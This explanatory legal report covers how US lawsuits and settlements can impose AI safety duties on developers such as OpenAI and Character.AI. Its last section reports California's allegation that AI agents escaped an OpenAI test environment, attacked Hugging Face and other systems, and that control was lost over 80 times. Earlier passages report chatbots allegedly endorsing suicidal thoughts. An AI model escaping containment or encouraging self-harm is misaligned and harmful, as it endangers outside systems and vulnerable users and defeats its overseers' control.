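# Setting AI safety obligations through lawsuits and negotiated settlements

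## How a lawsuit or settlement comes to bind a company

Safety rules for companies usually come from a legislature or an agency it has authorized to write them. In the United States, they can also come from a lawsuit or the threat of one. A judge can order a company to change a product, or the company can promise to change it in order to end or avoid a case. Either way, the company then has a duty that somebody can enforce. An AI safety obligation is an enforceable duty to do or not do something to reduce the harm an AI system may cause. It falls on developers, the companies that train AI models, and in particular on frontier developers, which train the most capable ones.

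Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on AI safety, so much of the work falls to the courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, recommended suits by injured people as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, was critical of relying on liability for injuries, which he called "America's current default governance mechanism for frontier AI development". He proposed that developers be shielded from part of that liability if they submit to certification by private bodies.

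Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, without waiting for Congress to act. By October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits, according to the Platformer newsletter article *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from two days that month: eight from states, one on behalf of a proposed class and four on behalf of individuals. These are allegations, and OpenAI responds that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

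### From a general duty to a specific one

When no law mentions the safety measure at issue, a judge mostly applies older, very general law. Tort law, which covers injuries that one party wrongfully causes another, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. State consumer protection laws forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Neither depends on the technology involved. A court case can make such a general duty definite in four ways: a costly judgment, a ruling that later courts follow, an order, or a promise.

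A lawsuit can put pressure on a company through the damages it may have to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a case in which a developer's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. No statute sets out how strong the containment should have been, but a jury can still decide whether the company took reasonable care, and courts give heavy weight to the industry's own safety standards and practices. If the company fell short, it pays damages. The judgment does not order the company to build better containment, but it gives the company and other developers a financial reason to do so. No plaintiff can collect more than the company has, however, so damages deter least where the possible harm is largest. A company that fears lawsuits may also prefer not to investigate or record what its models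 could do, because the records might later help to prove negligence.

A ruling can also become law for everyone else. American judges make most tort law as they decide cases, and when an appeals court explains why a defendant was liable, the courts below it must follow that reasoning in later cases. A jury's verdict, by contrast, binds only the parties. Ball recounts a large change of this kind in product liability. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person hurt by a mass-produced good had to rely on the seller's warranty, often full of disclaimers, or prove negligence, which was very hard. Judges and legal scholars then began to treat manufacturers as liable for injuries from defective products, however careful the manufacturers had been. In 1964 the American Law Institute, a private body that writes up the common rules of American law, put the new standard into a model text, and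 within a few years most states recognised it. Nothing comparable exists yet for general-purpose AI. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on its developers' liability, and they warned that states could diverge, as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

An injunction is more direct because the judge names the required measure. It is a court order to do or stop doing something, with penalties for disobedience. In November 2026, California's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

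A company can also bind itself by making a promise to end a case or keep one from starting, as OpenAI did in its October 2025 memorandum with California over its corporate restructuring. Such a promise can go further than what a judge could order. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued the city for discrimination and agreed with it on promotion targets. The firefighters' union objected that a judge could not have ordered those targets after a trial. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this objection because the duties in such a settlement come from the parties' agreement, not from the statute behind the complaint. By the same reasoning, a developer could agree to outside testing of its models that no existing law would let a judge impose.

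A precedent applies to every company in a jurisdiction but usually requires only that they "take reasonable care", while an injunction or a promise can set a specific test, feature or deadline for one company. The measures also tend to address the kind of injury that led to the case. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, said in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* that suits over chatbots could lead to mandatory tests for specific harms before release. He conceded that this is narrower than the safety testing some people want.

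### The instruments compared

Lawsuits and settlements bind companies mainly through six instruments, two of which are consent judgments and consent orders. A consent judgment, also called a consent decree, is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. A consent order is the equivalent at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition.

| Instrument | Who agrees to it | What a judge checks | Public? | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
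|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages judgment | Nobody has to; the court imposes it | Whether the company is liable and for how much | Yes | The plaintiff who won | Seizure of assets to cover the debt, plus interest |
| Injunction | Nobody has to; the court imposes it | Whether the law permits an order and the facts justify it | Yes | The party that won it, through the court | Contempt of court: fines and, in extreme cases, jail |
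| Consent judgment | The plaintiff and the company | Whether the terms are lawful, fair and within the scope of the case | Yes, as a rule | The parties, by returning to the same court | Contempt of court |
| FTC consent order | The FTC and the company | Nothing at the outset; the FTC decides after public comment | Yes | The FTC, in federal court | A civil penalty for each violation, possibly an injunction |
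| Memorandum with an attorney general | The attorney general and the company | Nothing, unless a dispute reaches court | If the attorney general publishes it | The attorney general | Depends on the text; typically a suit on the agreement or on the original claims |
| Private settlement | The parties to the suit | Usually nothing; class settlements, and many that involve children, need approval | Often confidential | Usually only those who signed | Damages for breach of contract, sometimes an order to perform |

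A judge who receives a proposed consent judgment does not retry the case, but can approve the settlement only within limits. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland*, the U.S. Supreme Court said the settlement must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, fall within the general scope of the complaint, further the aims of the law behind it, and break no law. The trial judge in that case refused to rule on the first version because the parties had left the union out of their talks. After forty hours of supervised negotiation, the union's members voted the result down. The judge then approved a revised version that ran for four years instead of nine, and kept authority to enforce and modify it.

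Plaintiffs generally prefer a consent judgment to a plain contract because of that continuing authority, as Lehman and Phelps explain in *Consent Decree*, a legal reference entry. Suppose a developer promises parental controls and does not deliver them. The other side can return to the same judge and ask for a finding of contempt if the promise was part of a consent judgment, but under a private settlement it normally has to file a new lawsuit, because a settlement outside any court order is an ordinary contract. *What's an Attorney to Do?*, a paper on federal jurisdiction over settlements, quotes an appeals court making this point.

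Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Ins. Co. of America*, parties settling a federal lawsuit may ask the judge to write the settlement into the order that closes the case, or to keep authority to enforce it. If the order does neither, a federal judge generally cannot enforce the settlement later just because it ended a case in that court.

The FTC can obtain a binding order without a judge. When it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint, and the company may then sign a consent agreement, without admitting liability, and waive its right to challenge the order in court. The commission usually takes public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final (FTC, 2025). If the company later violates the order, a federal court sets a civil penalty for each violation. PolicyRisk, an unofficial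 reference site, lists the 2026 maximum as $53,088 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a whole year would cost at most about $19.4 million. That is a small sum for a large developer, so the number of violations a court counts matters far more than the maximum for each.

### Who sues, and what they want

People hurt by a product, or their surviving families, sue mainly for compensation. Many also want the product changed, but because the case is theirs, they may give up that demand in exchange for money. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group, helped file the four individual suits of October 2026 and had already brought a dozen against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that California's courts have grouped many of the earlier suits into one coordinated proceeding.

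A class action lets a few named people sue for everyone in the same position. It suits harms that affect many people but are too small for any one of them to justify hiring a lawyer. In one class complaint, a mother and her two children object to how OpenAI acquired children's data. Most class members never speak to the lawyers who represent them, so a judge has to approve any settlement.

An attorney general sues on the public's behalf and needs no injured client. States typically ask for money and for an order to change the company's conduct. Oregon's November 2026 suit seeks $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). The eight states that sued in October allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe although its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design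 With Consumer Laws*, note that each of the eight sued in its own state court and that there are no federal AI rules. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June, so by October nine courts had many of the same claims before them, and their judges do not have to reach the same conclusions.

Federal agencies want compliance with the statutes they administer. The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents and answer written questions before filing a case, while private plaintiffs can do so only once their suit is under way. This is a considerable advantage with AI, because its risks are often visible only from inside the company developing it.

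Advocacy groups also sue, sometimes for much broader orders. In a November 2026 suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked the court to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade-press article based on MediaPost's reporting.

These motives shape what a settlement contains. Lawyers distinguish the payment from the conduct terms, which are the clauses about what the company must do. A plaintiff who answers to the public has more reason to hold out for conduct terms than a family that needs compensation now.

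### Why most cases settle, and what that leaves undecided

A trial is slow and expensive, and either side may lose it. The U.S. Supreme Court has described a consent judgment as a compromise in which each party gives up something it might have won to avoid that cost and risk. Cleveland's lawyer said the city had been losing cases of this type for eight years and saw no point in fighting another.

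Companies have further reasons to settle. A settlement with the FTC requires no admission of wrongdoing, and its terms tend to be milder than those the company would face after a loss, according to IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), from an association of privacy professionals. The terms can be milder even though, as the Supreme Court has noted, a settlement may go further than a trial could. Agreement widens the range of possible terms, and bargaining decides how much of that range the plaintiff gets. A developer facing dozens of similar suits also has reason to settle the strongest case and fight the weakest, because a published loss on appeal would help all the other plaintiffs.

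The drawback of settling is that it does little to develop the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, and that those that reach judgment can take years or even decades. A settlement contains no ruling that the company breached a duty, so later judges have no precedent to follow. Rulings from earlier in the case, such as a refusal to dismiss it, usually survive and can help other plaintiffs, but they seldom establish what reasonable care requires. FTC consent orders have a similar limit. If the agency wins a contested administrative case, it can later seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice, but it acknowledges that it cannot do so on the basis of a consent order.

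Settled cases can have effects beyond their own terms, because the threat of long litigation can by itself change a company's behaviour, as van der Merwe and colleagues also point out. But a developer that tightens its safeguards out of caution has no legal duty to keep them that way. A settlement also leaves the underlying legal question undecided until another plaintiff sues. This happened in January 2026, when the chatbot company Character.AI and Google settled with a Florida family in one of the first cases to test whether developers are liable for harm tied to a chatbot's conversations.

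## Choosing a legal claim that can support a safety duty

The Florida family's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), produced one substantial ruling before it settled. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the app's chatbots, mostly ones that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all of Garcia's claims to go forward.

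Like any plaintiff, Garcia had to choose a claim that the law already recognises, prove its elements (the facts it requires) and accept the remedies it offers, so arguing that the app was dangerous was not enough. Negligence and product liability mostly lead to money damages. Consumer protection law and public nuisance give a judge clearer power to order changes, but neither applies neatly to the design of an AI model.

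### Negligence and the price of a precaution

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

The duty was in dispute in *Garcia* because Florida law does not ordinarily make anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide. One exception is a hospital that has taken charge of a patient. Garcia argued that the company had comparable control over its app, but Conway found no authority for that. She instead found a duty on the broader ground that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the risks, partly because Google employees had warned years earlier that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. On this reasoning, a developer that releases a chatbot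 to the public knowing its dangers owes a duty of care, and most developers publicly acknowledge some dangers.

The company breached its duty if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

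Suppose that a developer could spend $50 million on stronger containment and so remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the cost of the containment, so omitting it is negligent. But omitting it would not be negligent if the probability were below 1 in 2,000, and nobody can currently estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI accident that precisely. Each side would hire experts whose estimates supported its case.

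If a court classed frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives in a populated area, a plaintiff could win damages however careful the developer had been. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, but courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they usually decline to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control.

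### How a safety policy becomes evidence

A jury cannot calculate with a probability that nobody has measured, so it will tend to compare the company's conduct with what careful companies do. This is why industry standards matter so much. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that obeying existing regulations is usually necessary to avoid liability, but not sufficient.

A company's own policy can also provide a standard for judging its conduct. In a June 2026 complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), Florida's attorney general relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on testing models for catastrophic risks before release. According to Florida, the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors. Florida alleges that OpenAI instead evaluated its GPT-4o model in one week,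 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who asked for more time. No statute said how long the tests should take, so the framework gives the state a definite standard to compare them against.

Some plaintiffs go further and argue that a company takes on a legal duty when it sets up safety teams and publicly emphasises its users' well-being. Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking. Plaintiffs make this argument in two suits against OpenAI, *Raine* and *Brooks*, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a defence-side article. The firm reports that courts have not accepted a broad version of the argument, and expects early claims to depend on how specific the promise was and whether anyone relied on it.

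This gives developers a perverse incentive to promise less. A developer that publicly commits to three months of testing and manages two is easier to sue than one that tests for two months but promised nothing. Arnold & Porter warn that marketing materials and blog posts "can quickly become evidence" and recommend disciplined communications. Industry custom limits the incentive, because a company that abandons a practice its rivals still follow will look careless whatever its policy says. This limit is weak when only a handful of companies train frontier models, since two or three of them can change the custom by weakening their policies together. Developers still have a reason to keep records, and the same firm advises them to write down why they made each safety decision because this can help them at trial.

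### Causation and other people's crimes

Causation is probably the hardest element to prove against an AI developer. The plaintiff has to show that a particular feature of the system caused a particular injury. Defendants can attribute the injury to an existing mental illness, other pressures in the person's life, or the user getting around the safeguards. Arnold & Porter compares these disputes to tobacco and pharmaceutical litigation, where evidence that a product was risky did not prove that it had injured a particular plaintiff.

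Plaintiffs' lawyers seem to present their cases with this defence in mind. One suit filed against OpenAI in October 2026 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and reports that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. These details remove some alternative explanations, but the family still has to prove its own explanation.

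Proof is even harder when the victim never used the system. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. When a third person did the harm, the developer can also argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. Courts generally accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and a developer that has warned the public about misuse will struggle to claim that it was. But some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

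Several suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University test the point. The gunman killed two people, and state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reviewing his conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In one of the civil suits, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, as Curley reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). In others, it argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). This second argument is the stronger of the two if the gunman could have found the same answers in a library, but it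 is weaker if ChatGPT encouraged him, as one plaintiff alleges. Victims' families and survivors have since amended their complaints, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those as well, as Mathur-Ashton reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026).

A plaintiff who proves negligence normally receives damages, but individuals sometimes also obtain a court order, at least a temporary one. In April 2026, after an alleged stalker's former girlfriend sued, a San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep his account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

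### Product liability and the *Garcia* ruling

In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. This helps plaintiffs because they may not need to prove carelessness, though many states mix negligence-like tests into the doctrine. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Evidence of a feasible safer design is often decisive. A product can also be defective because the company failed to warn of a danger. The remedy is damages, sometimes including punitive damages.

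The obvious weak point of a product liability claim is whether software counts as a product. Florida follows the American Law Institute's model text on product liability, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common view in 2024 was that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

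In *Garcia*, Conway held that Character.AI was a product only so far as the claims arose from the app's design. She drew on an earlier case in which a Florida judge treated the Lyft app as a product because the plaintiff blamed a crash on the app's design, not on ideas expressed in it. Some of Garcia's complaints were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Others were about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide.

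This distinction helps anyone who wants courts to create safety duties. Age checks and usage limits count as design, and containment or testing before release presumably would too.

Goldman, a law professor, calls the distinction nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that design choices are themselves a form of expression, and that nobody can describe a defect in such an app without describing what the app does. This is convincing for the imitation of human speech, since a chatbot's stutter consists of words, but much less so for a missing reporting button. Goldman also argued that the Constitution prevents courts from requiring online age checks. That objection has been somewhat weaker since June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages.

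Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, on the theory that Google had contributed the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. This part of the ruling could matter more to frontier developers. Goldman warns that any developer licensing a model to other companies could then be strictly liable for whatever those companies build.

The defendants' main argument was that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. The First Amendment limits what courts can punish through private lawsuits as well as what legislatures can ban. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert this right for its users, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media, both of which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike.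 Conway also relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves the choice to a language model.

Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, that the question is who is speaking, and that Barrett's separate opinion is not binding law. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also concludes that the ruling was wrong. The critics are probably right that an appeals court would be reluctant to rule that readable text is not speech. A claim about design might still succeed, because a plaintiff could object to a missing age check without asking anyone to censor a conversation.

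*Garcia* resolved less than its prominence suggests. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence, a stage at which a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they add up to a plausible claim. She therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death, and she expressly left the speech question open. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The case settled before the court reached the merits. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

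### Later rulings and immunity for other people's content

The California cases against OpenAI could eventually produce more authoritative answers. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them in San Francisco (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Coordination does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

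Related claims can still proceed in another court. In April 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to pause a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. The federal suit is about his suicide, while a related state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of his mother, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

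The most advanced test of the design theory is a social media case. In March 2026 a California jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for design choices that harmed a young user. The companies argued that the verdict was barred by the First Amendment and by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people post. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict on June 9, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content it showed. Meta, which owns Instagram, expects to win on appeal.

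This helps AI plaintiffs more than *Garcia* does, because a jury had heard evidence. Section 230 should also be less of an obstacle for them than for people suing a social network. A chatbot's answers come from the company's own model, so the company cannot easily describe them as somebody else's content. It might still try where a user wrote the character or the text came from a search result.

Some states' laws remain an obstacle. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings, holding that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury, according to Arnold & Porter. Under that rule, a user who became delusional but suffered no physical injury might have no product liability claim.

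### Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law lets a plaintiff challenge what a company told its customers as well as what it sold them. In Florida, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. It is unfair if it offends public policy and is unethical or substantially injurious to consumers. A private plaintiff must also prove causation and actual damages.

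Florida can ask for an injunction and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

Garcia's consumer claim survived because she alleged that many characters said they were real people and that Sewell believed them. Goldman objects that such statements are part of the fiction, not marketing.

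The larger weakness of a deception claim is that a company can end the deception by changing its advertising. If OpenAI stopped describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, a court might have no continuing deception to forbid, even if ChatGPT itself stayed the same. An unfairness claim avoids this problem because it can cover the product's design. Florida includes inadequate safety testing among the practices it calls unfair. But the state has to show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury and that the product's benefits do not outweigh it. ChatGPT's usefulness to millions of people would count in OpenAI's favour.

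Consumer law also offers little to people who are not consumers. If someone uses a model to spread a computer worm, most of the victims will never have seen the developer's advertising.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance claim can cover victims who are not the defendant's customers. The state must show that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, such as public health or safety. A judge can then order the defendant to end the interference and help pay to repair its effects. Of the four claims, this comes closest to a general duty not to endanger the public.

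Public nuisance is also the least predictable claim. Many separate injuries to individual users do not automatically amount to interference with a public right, and some courts refuse to apply the doctrine to lawful products. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson for the latter reason in 2021. Florida's attorney general pleads a broad definition, under which a nuisance is any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. Read literally, that definition would cover a great many products, which gives a judge reason to narrow it.

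### Florida's ten counts

Florida could bring several of these claims together. Its June 1, 2026 complaint against OpenAI and Altman personally sets out ten counts, all of them allegations, based on largely the same facts.

| Count | Claim | What Florida alleges | What it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices | OpenAI sold a dangerous product while assuring the public that it was safe | Injunction, civil penalties, damages, restitution |
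| 4 | Unfair practice based on a federal children's privacy law | OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without verified parental consent | As for counts 1–3 |
| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI tested too little and failed to warn; Altman pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient review | Damages, possibly punitive for gross negligence |
| 7–8 | Product liability for design and for failure to warn | Safer designs were feasible, and users had no warning of self-harm, violence or addiction | Damages, possibly punitive |
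| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers | Damages |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health throughout the state | Money and an injunction |

Combining these claims protects Florida from losing the whole case on a single legal question. If a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, counts 7 and 8 fail, but the consumer, negligence and nuisance counts can continue. Florida asks for an injunction, which could impose a safety duty directly, only under counts 1 to 4 and count 10. If Florida won only on negligence and product liability, OpenAI would owe money but could decide for itself what to change.

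Count 4 uses a standard from a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, although Florida disclaims any federal claim. The disclaimer should help keep the case in state court.

Altman is a defendant in every count except the ninth. Florida's attorney general alleges that he personally decided which features went into production. He could have to pay a judgment with his own money, so it could influence an executive whom a fine on the company would not. Florida first has to establish that its courts have jurisdiction over him, because he lives in California. Character.AI's founders raised the same objection in *Garcia*, and Judge Conway postponed ruling on it so that the plaintiff could gather evidence about their role.

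### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Damages deter less when a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes. In the earlier calculation, the $50 million containment measure would prevent $100 million of expected harm. But a developer that can pay at most $20 billion faces an expected loss of only $20 million (0.001 × $20 billion). It would therefore save an expected $30 million by omitting the measure, even if it knew a court would call the omission negligent. The threat of damages would work only on a developer able to pay at least $50 billion.

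Uncertain proof makes this worse. If the victims have a 40 percent chance of proving causation, even a developer that could pay the full $100 billion faces an expected liability of only $40 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges also sometimes reduce liability they regard as enormous or indeterminate. OpenAI's valuation, which Florida puts above $850 billion, does not remove the problem, because the shares would be worth far less after a catastrophe the company had caused.

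Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy. An insurer covering the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least $100 million for the risk. If it waived that premium for developers that install the containment, a developer could save $100 million by spending $50 million. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are none for a disaster of this kind. Private insurers may also refuse to cover so large a sum. If an insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges both the same, insurance weakens the incentive to take precautions.

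Another proposal is to award punitive damages for near misses, meaning small accidents that could easily have been disasters. Suppose the missing containment also creates a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage. A punitive award of $3 billion after such an accident would add $30 million to the developer's expected liability, just enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

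An award that large would probably be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of nine times $10 million in compensation would be $90 million, which adds only $900,000 to the expected liability. A jury would also have to put a dollar value on a disaster that never happened, and developers would have a strong reason to hide their small accidents.

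A judge can issue an injunction requiring the $50 million containment measure without deciding whether the developer could have paid for the disaster.

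## Asking a judge to order safety measures

California asked for an injunction of this kind on November 16, 2026, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over an incident the previous July. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Unlike most earlier suits against OpenAI, which concern what ChatGPT told its users, this one concerns how the company trains and tests models internally, so an order in the state's favour could govern development as well as the finished product.

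### The Hugging Face incident and the investigation

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. The state alleges that during testing, OpenAI removes safeguards that it builds into its released models. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

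OpenAI itself announced the attack on July 21, Associated Press reports. It has since called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and tighter controls on agents, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The parties disagree about whether the law required such precautions earlier and whether a court should order them now.

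The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that OpenAI gave to the attorney general's office. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be a serious break-in or an agent opening a web page it was told not to visit. The number helps the state argue that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated accident. But a company that watches its agents closely will record more incidents than one that doesn't, so a high count doesn't by itself prove bad practice.

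The suit followed a dispute over information. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, dates the subpoena to September 30, less than seven weeks before the suit. The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will keep sharing information. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency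 From OpenAI* announced a similar demand from 15 states.

A state that thinks a company has ignored a subpoena can ask a judge to enforce it. The state can also get information by suing, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. A company such as OpenAI can object that a request is too broad or would expose trade secrets, but a judge then rules on the objection.

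California needs this information to write a good order as well as to win. A better-sealed environment is the remedy if the agents got out through a badly configured network, but it would not fix the main fault if the environment raised alarms and nobody responded.

### What the two legal grounds allow

California sued under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A judge can issue a different kind of order for each of these three types of practice.

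A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, such as one against unauthorised access to computers. A judge can forbid further violations of that law, but this adds little to what the law already required. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. Like other deception claims, this one might lead only to an order about what OpenAI says, which the company could obey by admitting that its monitoring was weak.

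The unfairness claim is more useful for safety because it concerns the testing itself, as does the nuisance claim. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that unsafe tests have too little social value to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people online. A judge who accepts this can order OpenAI to abate, or end, the nuisance. Abatement often means cleaning something up, as when California courts made paint manufacturers pay towards removing lead paint from older homes. Here there is nothing similar to remove, so the order would have to change how OpenAI runs future tests.

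OpenAI will presumably argue that one break-in at one company did not harm the general public. The state has partly anticipated this by alleging that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. The state can also argue that a public nuisance includes a threat to many people, although a judge may want more than the possibility of any computer on the internet being attacked next.

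OpenAI has said that "no human directed" the agents' actions, but this probably won't help it much in court. California law bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), an article on a separate suit by nonprofits. The state still has to prove that OpenAI's own practices were unfair, deceptive or a nuisance.

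The company's main public reply is that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. In the same statement, it says that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company can rarely defend itself by showing that others have the same problem, since a state does not have to sue every offender at once. The reply is stronger as a point about policy, because an injunction binds only OpenAI and those acting with it, so a competitor could go on running the tests that the judge had forbidden OpenAI to run.

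### What a judge needs before ordering a measure

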